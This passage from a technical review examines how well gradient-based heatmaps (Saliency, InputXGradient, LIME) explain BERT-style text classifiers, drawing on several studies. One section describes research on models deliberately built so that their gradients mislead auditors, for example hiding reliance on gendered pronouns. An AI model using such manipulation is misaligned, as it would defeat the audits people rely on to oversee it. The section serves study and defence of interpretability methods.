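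For each test text and method, they recorded which token had the highest score. Let $P$ be the distribution of these top tokens over the 20 positions, pooled over the ten seeds, and let $U$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each position 5%. Position bias is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two:

$$\text{bias} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i U_i \log_2 \frac{U_i}{M_i}}, \qquad M_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_i + U_i)$$

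The distance is 0 if every position ranks first equally often, and .92 if the same position always ranks first. If one position ranks first in 42% of texts and the others share the rest equally, the distance is .39. Lexical bias is the same measure applied to token types instead of positions.

| | BERT, words and stops | BERT, stops and commas | BERT, mixed punctuation | ModernBERT, words and stops | ModernBERT, stops and commas | ModernBERT, mixed punctuation |
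|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position bias, plain gradient | .39 | .53 | .44 | .24 | .66 | .05 |
| Position bias, InputXGradient | .18 | .37 | .30 | .11 | .36 | .05 |
| Position bias, LIME | .15 | .23 | .24 | .12 | .07 | .03 |
| Lexical bias, plain gradient | .04 | .06 | .34 | .30 | .01 | .56 |
| Lexical bias, InputXGradient | .02 | .06 | .16 | .16 | .04 | .34 |
| Lexical bias, LIME | .03 | .03 | .20 | .05 | .03 | .23 |

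The plain gradient is a form of Saliency, but Kamp and colleagues used ferret's default settings and do not name the reduction. The plain gradient had more position bias than InputXGradient in five of the six comparisons and the same in the sixth. On ModernBERT with stops and commas, it strongly favoured the first position, whereas on BERT most of the position bias was towards the end of the text. The difference in lexical bias was less consistent, with the plain gradient having more in four comparisons, the same in one and less in one. The lexical figures can't be compared across datasets, because the largest possible distance is .56 with two token types and .68 with three.

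A low figure on this test doesn't mean a method works, because random scores would also produce a figure close to zero. InputXGradient's lower bias may have a similar cause. The planted-token results suggested that on BERT it gives influential tokens large scores with a partly arbitrary sign. If so, the token with the largest gradient would rank first only about half the time. For a rough check, suppose the plain gradient favours a single position and InputXGradient ranks that position first half as often.

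| | Plain gradient, measured | Share of top ranks this implies | InputXGradient, expected from half that share | InputXGradient, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, words and stops | .39 | 42% | .21 | .18 |
| BERT, stops and commas | .53 | 60% | .29 | .37 |
| BERT, mixed punctuation | .44 | 48% | .24 | .30 |
| ModernBERT, words and stops | .24 | 24% | .11 | .11 |
| ModernBERT, stops and commas | .66 | 76% | .36 | .36 |

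The match is close for ModernBERT and looser for BERT, which may have favored several late positions. Arbitrary signs alone could therefore explain most of InputXGradient's advantage. The remaining comparison, .05 for both methods, is too close to sampling noise to be useful here.

LayerNorm biases Saliency towards tokens whose input vectors have a small spread, which may explain some of the lexical bias. The effect should be stronger in ModernBERT than in BERT, because BERT's position and segment vectors dilute it. This would fit the plain gradient's higher lexical bias on ModernBERT in two of the three datasets. Comparing each token's score with the spread of its vector would test the idea. This mechanism can't explain ModernBERT's preference for the first position, because a full stop has the same input vector at every position.

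### Is the bias in the method or the model?

Kamp and colleagues argue that if bias came only from the model, all methods would show the same bias on the same model. The methods show different biases, so at least some must add their own. The plain gradient's distribution over positions was the furthest from those of the other methods in five of six comparisons. Kamp and colleagues conclude that because the datasets rule out other explanations, the bias probably comes from the method, not the model.

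However, a classifier trained on noise still computes something from its input. It may respond more to the first token than to the tenth, because of its pretraining or chance patterns in the training labels. A heatmap that favoured the first token would then be faithful to the model. Disagreement between the plain gradient and LIME doesn't show that either is wrong, because they measure different things. Every heatmap also has a highest-scored token, even if no token noticeably affects the output.

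The variation between seeds suggests that training contributes to the bias. The runs used the same pretrained model and attribution methods, so differences between seeds must come from fine-tuning. The average distance between the position distributions of two seeds was .26 for BERT and .21 for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues compared the observed distances with those from simulated sets of ten models with random top tokens. The observed distances were larger than expected by chance for every model, method and dataset, which they take as evidence of systematic patterns.

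Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, made a similar observation. They moved a ten-word window through texts so that each word appeared at every position, and used a gradient-based method to score the positions in four decoder models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3. The resulting profiles favoured the most recent words and hardly changed when the words were shuffled, with correlations above .99. Kamp and colleagues would count a preference that ignores content as explanation bias, but Rahimi and colleagues take its stability as evidence that it belongs to the model. They acknowledge that other attribution methods might give different results.

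There are theoretical reasons to expect such preferences in decoder models, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) derive position preferences from this restriction, residual connections and the encoding of position. Their predictions closely matched the measured influence of input tokens in 30 model-dataset combinations. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) studies the preference in untrained transformers, using the L2 norm of the gradient at each position. These results don't carry over directly to BERT and ModernBERT, which let tokens attend in both directions, but they make it plausible that a model could have such a preference without learning it from the labels.

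One could test whether the model really was more sensitive to some positions by changing the token at each position and recording the absolute change in the logit. Kamp and colleagues instead used the mixed-punctuation data to measure sufficiency, by keeping only the top token, and comprehensiveness, by removing it. (Their prose swaps the two definitions, but their formulas are the usual ones.) All the averages were between −.07 and .01. The plain gradient's were zero to two decimals, so these measures did not reveal its strong position bias on BERT.

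They conclude that the two measures can't detect this kind of bias in a model that hasn't learned its task. The averaging may also hide real effects. The paper describes the measures as changes in the probability of the correct label, and the labels here are random. A token that always pushed the output towards one class would raise that probability in about half of the texts and lower it in the other half, so the average would be near zero even if the token had a large effect.

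### A task the models could learn

Kamp and colleagues also trained both models to recognise causal statements, such as those with "because" or "as a result of". Each text joined three sentences that were either all causal or all non-causal, and the dataset included all six orders of every set of three. If the same sentence provides the strongest evidence in every order, it appears equally often in each position, so an unbiased method should pick each position a third of the time.

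Both models scored above .98 on F1, and the plain gradient no longer stood out. On causal texts, the most biased method for BERT was a version of Integrated Gradients. For ModernBERT it was Partition SHAP, which hides groups of tokens and had a bias of .11, against .01 for LIME. On non-causal texts, all of ModernBERT's figures were between .01 and .03. BERT's explanations were slightly biased towards the last sentence, especially for non-causal texts.

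These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because there are three positions instead of 20. But a strong preference for the first token would still have shown up as a preference for the first sentence. The plain gradient's large position bias on noise therefore does not reliably predict how it behaves on a model that has learned a clear rule. That bias is more relevant to texts in which the classifier detects little useful evidence. The causal test also can't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the model, since BERT itself may give more weight to the last of three similar sentences.

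### Randomising the weights

Another way to get a model with nothing to explain is to replace a trained model's weights with random values. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this to image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, layer by layer from the output down. If a heatmap stays the same, it can't depend on what the model learned. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them.

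The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. For InputXGradient, randomising the top layers reduced the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores to about zero, but the absolute scores still traced the outline of a bird in the photograph. InputXGradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so part of the image stays visible whatever the gradient is.

Embeddings have no such visible outline. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran the weight test on a BERT classifier for SST2, using Integrated Gradients with and without multiplication by the input. In both versions, the median cosine similarity between token scores before and after randomisation was about zero. Their explanation is that summing hundreds of embedding dimensions makes positive and negative values cancel,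 which removes any pattern carried over from the input.

This contrast between images and text may come partly from how similarity was measured. For images, Kokhlikyan and colleagues mainly measured visual similarity, but when they used rank correlation, it also fell to about zero. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) makes a related criticism of the 2018 tests, which often discarded the sign of the scores. It argues that a method can fail them for reasons other than ignoring the model's weights. Passing is weak evidence too, since a program that produced new random scores each time would pass. Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient.

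Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested Saliency with the L2 norm on BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. They trained each model on each of four datasets, then randomised the classification layers on top and left the pretrained encoder unchanged. To compare two heatmaps, they took the top 25% of tokens from each and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

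| Overlap of top tokens | Two trained classifiers with different seeds | Trained classifier and randomised classification layers |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, L2 | 68% | 69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 68% means the two sets share about 81% of their tokens, whereas random choices would give an overlap of about 14%. Saliency thus highlighted mostly the same tokens whether or not the classification layers had been trained. KernelSHAP, which hides random groups of tokens, distinguished the two cases much better.

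The cause is probably the shared encoder. Zafar and colleagues fine-tuned at most its last two layers, and the randomised classifier used the same encoder as the trained one. If the encoder's output is more sensitive to some tokens than others, those tokens will tend to have large gradients whatever the layers above do. A Saliency heatmap may therefore reflect how the pretrained encoder handles the text more than what the classifier learned from its labels. This is a bigger problem when the evidence is weak or spread over many words than when one planted token dominates the output.

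The paper also reports a removal test on the trained classifiers. It replaces tokens with the unknown-word token, from the highest score down, until the prediction changes. On average, this took 48% of the tokens when they were ranked by the L2 norm and 62% when they were ranked by InputXGradient. Random scores also took 62%. All four encoders apply LayerNorm to their input vectors, so the InputXGradient result fits the prediction that its signed ranking is unreliable in such models.

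With randomised classification layers, Saliency still usually did better than random scores on this test. On SST2 with BERT, its ranking required replacing 42% of the tokens, against 49% for a random order. Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure, which seems too harsh, because a network with random layers on top still responds to some tokens more than others, and a faithful method should find them. The result does show that beating random scores is an easy standard to meet.

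*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a higher one, named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses in a dead fish. An evaluator runs the whole analysis on $B$ randomised models as well as the real one and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised models that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 randomised models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about .048. The choice of randomisation determines what the test can show. Randomising only the classification layers tests whether those layers matter, while shuffling the labels tests whether the heatmap depends on the relationship between texts and labels.

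### False alarms about unused signals

Developers often look at heatmaps because they suspect that a model uses a particular shortcut. If the model ignores the suspected signal, the heatmap should leave it uncoloured. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They trained some models on data where a visible tag, such as a hospital's initials, was associated with one class. They called a model "spurious" if adding the tag to other images moved more than 85% of them to that class, and "normal" if the figure was below 10% for every class and signal tested.

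They then ran both kinds of model on images with the tag and compared each heatmap with a mask covering only the tag. The figures are structural similarity scores, which are 1 for identical images and below .005 for two unrelated natural images.

| Similarity to the tag mask | Hand | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, model that used the tag | .65 | .51 | .71 |
| Plain gradient, model that did not | .56 | .42 | .76 |
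| Integrated Gradients, model that used the tag | .67 | .47 | .79 |
| Integrated Gradients, model that did not | .46 | .41 | .77 |

On dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the mask slightly better for the model that did not rely on the tag. A developer therefore could not have concluded from a highlighted tag that the model depended on it. The test counts only changes of class, so the normal models may still have responded to the tag a little. But a small response doesn't justify a heatmap that looks almost the same as one from a model that relies on the tag.

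When the developer doesn't know about the spurious signal and sees only images without it, the heatmaps cannot highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues found that the methods they tested could not reliably reveal the model's reliance on the signal in that case. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to, and proposes a score that compares explanations from models that rely on a spurious signal with those from normal models.

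The study did not test InputXGradient or text, but the planted-token protocol could be used for a similar test on text classifiers. It already includes a second model trained without the planted tokens. Running Saliency on that model would show how often the method highlights "zeroa" anyway, which could well happen if the new token has a small input vector. High precision on the first model and low precision on the second would be much better evidence than high precision on the first alone.

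### Models with misleading gradients

Unlike the tests above, *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) used a model deliberately built to produce wrong heatmaps. The researchers trained a small network whose output was nearly the same for every class but whose gradients were large for tokens they chose, then combined it with an ordinary BERT classifier. In the combined model, the BERT classifier determined the predictions, while the small network dominated the gradients.

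This is possible because a function can be steep and still stay close to zero. One example is $h(x) = 0.01 \sin(1000x)$. Adding $h$ to a model's output never changes the output by more than 0.01, but can change its gradient by as much as 10. The new gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change in $x$, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if the word were missing.

The combined model made the same predictions as the original 99% of the time for sentiment and 98% of the time for sentence pairs. The table shows how often the first token had the highest score. Wang and colleagues use "Gradient" to mean the absolute value of the dot product, which is an unsigned form of InputXGradient.

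| First token ranked highest | InputXGradient, original | InputXGradient, combined | Integrated Gradients, original | Integrated Gradients, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3% | 99.5% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Sentence pairs | 0.6% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Question answering | 0.5% | 49.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

Directing the gradients toward common words such as "the" and "of" worked nearly as well for sentiment classification. One of these words ranked highest in 97.2% of the sentiment texts, up from 13.9%. The method also worked on an LSTM.

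Saliency would also have been misleading on the combined model, judging by an attack that Wang and colleagues ran, although they did not plot Saliency scores. The attack repeatedly replaces the token with the largest gradient norm, which is the token that L2 Saliency ranks first. On the combined model, it usually began with the first token, and replacing that token mostly had little effect. One replacement changed the prediction for 31.7% of the sentiment texts with the original model, but it took two replacements to change a similar share with the combined model.

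Integrated Gradients was much harder to manipulate. The value of a function like $h$ is nearly the same at the baseline and the input, so its steep rises and falls along the path between them largely cancel. But when Wang and colleagues also retrained the original sentiment classifier to have small gradients, Integrated Gradients ranked the first token highest in 47.8% of the texts.

In a further test, they trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data with few female surgeons and few male physicians. In the original model, pronouns such as "he" and "her" had InputXGradient scores 15% above the token average. In the combined model, their scores were 56% below average, although accuracy was almost the same (95.5% against 95.9%). An auditor who relied on the combined model's heatmap could have concluded that gender had little effect on the predictions.

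A gradient heatmap from a model of unknown origin is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores something. Inspecting the weights may not help, because a developer can disguise the second network. Fine-tuning might remove it but would also change the model being audited. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. LIME doesn't use gradients, so this manipulation doesn't affect it, although other researchers have found ways to fool LIME. An auditor with a specific suspicion can also test it directly, for example by swapping the pronouns in each biography and counting how many predictions change.

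## What people read in a heatmap

People may disagree with the words a heatmap highlights or find the map hard to take in, and these are separate problems. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, scored Saliency and DeepLIFT on a film-review classifier against words that annotators had marked. Both methods had a token F1 of .295. This measure combines the share of highlighted tokens that annotators marked with the share of marked tokens that the method highlighted. Sparseness, which is higher when a few tokens hold most of the total score, was .49 for DeepLIFT and .29 for Saliency. Two methods can therefore agree equally well with annotators and still produce maps that look quite different.

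### Agreement with human rationales

A rationale is the set of words that an annotator marks as the reason for a label. Atanasova and colleagues compared heatmaps with rationales using average precision. This measure goes down the heatmap's ranking of tokens and, at each token the annotator marked, takes the share of tokens so far that are marked. The average of these shares is 1 if all the marked tokens come first. The table gives the mean over all texts. It includes only the mean version of Saliency because both versions had nearly identical results.

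| | BERT e-SNLI | BERT reviews | BERT tweets | CNN e-SNLI | CNN reviews | CNN tweets | LSTM e-SNLI | LSTM reviews | LSTM tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, mean | .614 | .187 | .725 | .600 | .114 | .816 | .502 | .108 | .710 |
| InputXGradient, mean | .356 | .118 | .620 | .435 | .121 | .736 | .364 | .098 | .570 |
| InputXGradient, L2 | .624 | .193 | .774 | .580 | .113 | .774 | .511 | .110 | .697 |
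| Random | .297 | .079 | .573 | .297 | .079 | .573 | .297 | .079 | .573 |

Random scores did well on tweets because the rationales covered about half of each tweet, but only 7% of each review. On BERT, InputXGradient matched people's rationales best when reduced by the L2 norm. Its usual form ranks tokens by the dot product and was only slightly better than random. Cancellation between positive and negative products would explain this gap, as it did in the removal test.

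Some of the agreement with annotators did not depend on what the models had learned. On reviews, Saliency scored .108 for the trained LSTM and .106 for LSTMs with random weights, but on BERT, random weights lowered Saliency to the level of random scores. Atanasova and colleagues also computed every heatmap for the correct class, even when the classifier predicted another. For a misclassified text, the heatmap therefore shows evidence for the correct class, which annotators are more likely to have marked than the words that led to the mistake.

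Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, tested InputXGradient and five other methods, but not Saliency. Three machine-learning experts annotated 100 film reviews and 100 tweets. For reviews, InputXGradient's agreement with the annotations ranged from .066 on BERT base to .313 on DeBERTa-xlarge, a much larger model. For tweets, it ranged from .097 to .396. InputXGradient had the lowest agreement of the six methods on the two smallest models. LIME scored between .469 and .969.

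These figures are not comparable with those of Atanasova and colleagues, who reported .620 for InputXGradient on tweets with BERT base. Mersha and colleagues define their measure so that a word counts only if it has the same rank in the heatmap and in the experts' list. Moving the top word to the bottom of an otherwise identical list would leave no matches. Under that definition, LIME's .969 would mean that it ranked words almost exactly as the experts did, which is surprisingly high because ranking the words in a review by importance is such a loose judgement.

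Annotators also disagree with one another. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) counts a word as part of the rationale if any annotator marked it, and reports that agreement with these rationales varies with the dataset and with how one turns scores into highlighted words. On HateXplain, a dataset of annotated hate speech, attention had the highest token F1, .60, followed by Integrated Gradients, with InputXGradient behind both. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) includes a soft measure that bases each token's target on how many annotators marked it, so a method loses less for missing a word that only one person marked.

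### Why a correct heatmap can look wrong

Suppose the classifier that responds only to "zq" receives the text "A dull lifeless film zq", and an annotator marks "dull" and "lifeless". A heatmap that ranks "zq" first, followed by "dull" and "lifeless", has an average precision of (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or .58. One that ranks "dull" and "lifeless" first scores 1, although neither word affected the output. In this example, choosing the method with the highest human agreement would mean choosing the one that ranks "zq" too low.

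This can happen even when a classifier works properly. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that the patterns a classifier learns serve its training objective and don't have to match how people understand the task.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows that even an accurate highlight can mislead. The paper studies classifiers with two parts, a selector that chooses some words and a predictor that sees only those words. Many researchers would call the highlight faithful because it shows exactly what the predictor received. But the selector may already have chosen a class and signaled it to the predictor through its choice of words. To test whether this could happen, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network on the pattern of selected positions alone, without the words. On news articles with four topics, it predicted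 the classifier's decision 35% to 42% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The design allows the predictor to use this pattern, though the result doesn't prove that it did.

Their invented film review says that the history of Iran was interesting but that the film was disappointingly short. A selector could decide on the basis of "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed". A reader would find that highlight sensible and miss the actual cause. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with two highlighted versions of a product review. The version that is easier to understand is less useful because its selector has clearly made decisions that the reader can't see.

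Readers of Saliency and InputXGradient heatmaps can make a similar mistake, although these methods have no selector. Someone who sees "disappointed" in red may assume that the model weighed the reviewer's opinion. The score measures only the gradient at that word, and the model may have learned that the word is common in negative reviews without distinguishing "disappointed" from "not disappointed".

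### Guessing the label from a few words

In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could recognise a text's label from its highest-scored words alone. They used 100 film reviews and 100 news articles that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly. For each text and method, they showed workers the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words in their original places, with dots replacing the other words. Workers chose a class or "I don't know". Five people did each task, and a text counted as recognised if the correct label got the most votes. No worker saw the same text twice.

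The study recruited 800 workers, half of them for a second experiment on misclassified texts. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified texts that workers recognised. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to the harder settings, usually those with fewer words.

| | Reviews, 5 words | Reviews, 40 words | Reviews, overall | News, 5 words | News, 40 words | News, overall |
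|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 75 | 85 | 79.5 | 65 | 77 | 72.9 |
| InputXGradient | 46 | 52 | 52.1 | 61 | 74 | 71.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 74 | 87 | 82.3 | 79 | 80 | 82.0 |
| Attention, all layers | 66 | 84 | 78.5 | 73 | 80 | 76.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 67 | 53.5 | 61 | 77 | 68.1 |
| LIME | 30 | 44 | 39.0 | 33 | 75 | 62.9 |
| Random | 25 | 54 | 42.9 | 46 | 73 | 64.1 |

Saliency, Integrated Gradients and attention did significantly better than random words on both datasets, but InputXGradient, DeepLIFT and LIME did not. On reviews, five words chosen by Saliency were more useful to workers than 40 chosen by InputXGradient. Saliency and InputXGradient shared only 38% of their top 40 words in film reviews, while InputXGradient and DeepLIFT shared 87%.

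Lu and colleagues used Captum's default settings, which give absolute values for Saliency and signed values for InputXGradient. If they then summed each token's values, InputXGradient's poor result on reviews would be consistent with earlier tests on BERT, where its signs were unreliable. The defaults may also have hurt LIME, whose results on planted tokens depended on having enough altered copies of each text.

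This test measures how well the chosen words convey the label to a person. It doesn't check whether the model used those words, so a correct map of the "zq" classifier would fail because "zq" means nothing to the workers. The test also doesn't show how well people read a heatmap, since the workers saw no colours and could not read the rest of the text.

Workers sometimes recognised a text from fewer words but failed when they saw more, which Lu and colleagues call a "Flip". In their example, workers recognised a negative review from five or ten words picked by Integrated Gradients but not from 20, perhaps because a word like "well" then appeared. On reviews, 31 of the 100 texts flipped with Saliency, 54 with InputXGradient and 42 with random scores. On news, the figures were 29, 28 and 19.

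The researchers attribute Flips to the strong meaning of individual words. Pixels are different, because seeing more of a cat rarely makes it harder to recognise. But chance must also play a part, because different people judged each version of a text. If InputXGradient's five outcomes for each review were independent, its success rates would produce about 78 Flips in 100 texts. It produced 54, so the Flips alone are not evidence that the extra words misled anyone.

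When workers saw five words from each misclassified review, they recognised the true label of 33% of the texts with Saliency and 28% with InputXGradient, compared with 75% and 46% for correctly classified reviews. This fall may be a good sign for someone investigating an error, because a faithful map should highlight the words that misled the model. But the reported figures count a wrong guess and "I don't know" as the same failure, so they don't show whether the highlighted words suggested the wrong label or no label at all. Asking workers which label the model had predicted would be a more direct test.

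### What colours do to perceived importance

Even readers who see the whole heatmap do not read the scores exactly as displayed. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 people 150 short English reviews with a red background behind every word. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The strength of the red was random, so any pattern in the ratings that the colour did not explain had to come from the reader or the text.

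Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, but at the same colour strength, ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that longer words look more important because they have a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower in longer sentences, and strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones. Some participants wrote that they had used their own judgement. One gave a full stop a 3 despite its red colour because it was hard to see why punctuation would matter. If a classifier relied on a punctuation shortcut, a developer could make the same mistake and discount the one token that the heatmap had correctly highlighted.

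The word-length effect also appeared in a German study with 25 people and in an English study with 60 people that used Integrated Gradients instead of random scores. A word's position in the sentence had a significant effect only in the German study, so the evidence for a position effect is weak.

The colour of neighbouring words can also change how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) collected importance ratings from 100 people on Wikipedia sentences. With random scores, a strongly coloured left neighbour in the same phrase tended to raise a word's rating, so "York" could seem more important because of the colour on "New". Neighbours outside the phrase made the word seem less important by contrast. With scores from SHAP, another attribution method, right neighbours within the phrase had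 effects in both directions. Jacovi and colleagues treat the study as proof that such effects exist in one common setting, not as a general rule for every display.

Long words may look more important in a heatmap for two reasons. They often split into several tokens, whose added scores give the word a stronger colour, and they fill a larger area with that colour.

In the study by Schuff and colleagues, bar charts above the words removed the word-length effect because every bar had the same width, but they did not remove the effect of a word's rank within the sentence. Bars may also take more effort to read. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) tested displays of attention weights on medical documents, and participants rated bar length highest for frustration and effort. How helpful they found the highlighted words depended on both the display and the type of article.

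People may read a heatmap accurately and still not get what they want from it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) studied explanations for detecting fake reviews. The vast majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively, mainly because it did not connect the words to any reasoning. A few valued it for quick reading, and several suggested combining it with a written explanation.

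### What makes a map look clean

A map looks clean when a few words have strong colour, the rest have almost none, and the coloured words form a few blocks. Display settings can produce much of this effect without any change in the method. The table uses invented scores for a review that a classifier labels negative. Both methods rank the tokens in the same order by absolute score. The last two columns divide each score by the largest. For InputXGradient, red marks support for "negative" and blue marks evidence against it, while Saliency has only one colour.

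| Token | Saliency | InputXGradient | Saliency display | InputXGradient display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 1.00 | 2.00 | 100% | 100% red |
| great | 0.80 | −1.20 | 80% | 60% blue |
| scene | 0.50 | −0.40 | 50% | 20% blue |
| film | 0.40 | 0.20 | 40% | 10% red |
| one | 0.35 | −0.12 | 35% | 6% blue |
| with | 0.30 | 0.08 | 30% | 4% red |
| a | 0.25 | 0.04 | 25% | 2% red |

Both methods have the same precision@k by absolute score, whichever mask is used. But Saliency colours the entire review, because its scores are norms, and a norm is zero only if every entry of the gradient is zero. "Dull" and "great" hold half of Saliency's total score and 79% of InputXGradient's total absolute score. InputXGradient leaves some words almost white because its products can cancel when summed, but readers must follow two colours, one for positive scores and one for negative scores.

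Squaring the Saliency scores raises the top two words' share from 50% to 71%, so the map looks cleaner although the ranking is the same. Taking absolute values of InputXGradient also simplifies the map by leaving one colour, but hides that "great" counts against the prediction.

Rescaling can mislead readers more, because some software stretches scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With the signed InputXGradient scores, this leaves "great" with no colour and gives "a" 39% of full colour. The second most influential word then looks irrelevant, and a nearly neutral one looks moderately important. Dividing the scores by the largest absolute value and using white for zero avoids this.

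If each text has its own colour scale, its top word always gets full colour. Jacovi and colleagues instead divided all SHAP scores by the largest in their data, so that the same colour meant the same score in every sentence. But one text with an extreme score can then make all the others look pale.

A threshold removes weak colours but adds a sharp boundary. A 50% cutoff leaves "dull", "great" and "scene" coloured for Saliency, and "dull" and "great" for InputXGradient, or only "dull" if the display drops negative scores. Readers may draw such a boundary even without a threshold. Schuff and colleagues found that participants treated very light colours as a separate category, although the underlying scores were continuous.

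*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) found that the display design and score distribution of image heatmaps affect how well people think a map matches an object. A study that asks people which of two text methods is better should therefore use the same colour scale and threshold for both, because differences in display could affect their answers.

### A mask trained to form blocks

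One can also train a network to produce tidy explanations instead of adjusting the display. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) did this in *What You Read is What You Classify* for a transformer that classifies DNA sequences, reading them as tokens of six DNA letters each. The study does not use a text model or test Saliency or InputXGradient, but because its classifier is a transformer that reads tokens, it shows what can happen when an explanation has to look clean.

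The classifier assigns a sequence of about 250 tokens to one of four superkingdoms, 55 phyla and 1,878 genera. A second network, the Explainer, gives every token a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the token's embedding. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the Explainer learns from a loss with four parts. One rewards correct classification of the masked sequence, and another rewards uncertainty when only the hidden parts remain. The third penalises large masks, as well as masks outside a set range of sizes. The last encourages blocks by penalising differences between neighbouring mask values:

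$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i |m_i - m_{i+1}|$$

Here $Z$ is the number of tokens and $m_i$ is the mask value of token $i$. The same penalty applies to the masks for the other classes.

This penalty can favour including tokens that the classifier doesn't need. Suppose a useless token sits between two useful ones, and mask size has no limits. Before division by $Z$, showing only the useful tokens gives a penalty of 2 for area plus 4 for the four changes between shown and hidden, or 6 in total. Showing all three gives 3 + 2 = 5, which is lower even though one of the tokens is irrelevant. A test with separate planted tokens would count that extra token as an error.

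The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights every category equally. Rounding sets each mask value to 0 or 1, and inverting a mask shows what it hid.

| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.67% |
| Graded mask | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Rounded mask | 76.42% | 52.6% | 40.86% |
| Inverted graded mask | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |
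| Inverted rounded mask | 44.85% | 26.20% | 4.92% |

With graded masks, genus accuracy fell by less than two points. Rounding the masks lowered accuracy by another 29 points, even though the rounded masks still showed about two thirds of the tokens. The low mask values must therefore have let through information that the classifier needed. The rounded masks are easier to read, with three or four blocks in most sequences, but a reader who took those blocks for the whole explanation would miss much of what kept accuracy high.

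The inverted masks confirm that the hidden parts were less useful, but the comparison is uneven because the rounded mask shows about twice as many tokens as its inverse. Randomly placed masks of the same size would show how much of the gap comes from choosing the right tokens. Berman and colleagues also found that some positions had higher mask values on average, which they think preprocessing probably caused. They compare the readability of their masks with that of LIME's explanation on one example, where LIME's important tokens are widely scattered. If the classifier does combine distant tokens, a scattered map may be more accurate.

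In a text model such as BERT, a graded mask would have to come after the first LayerNorm. Otherwise LayerNorm would undo the scaling, and a token could look faint in the heatmap while the classifier still received it at full strength.
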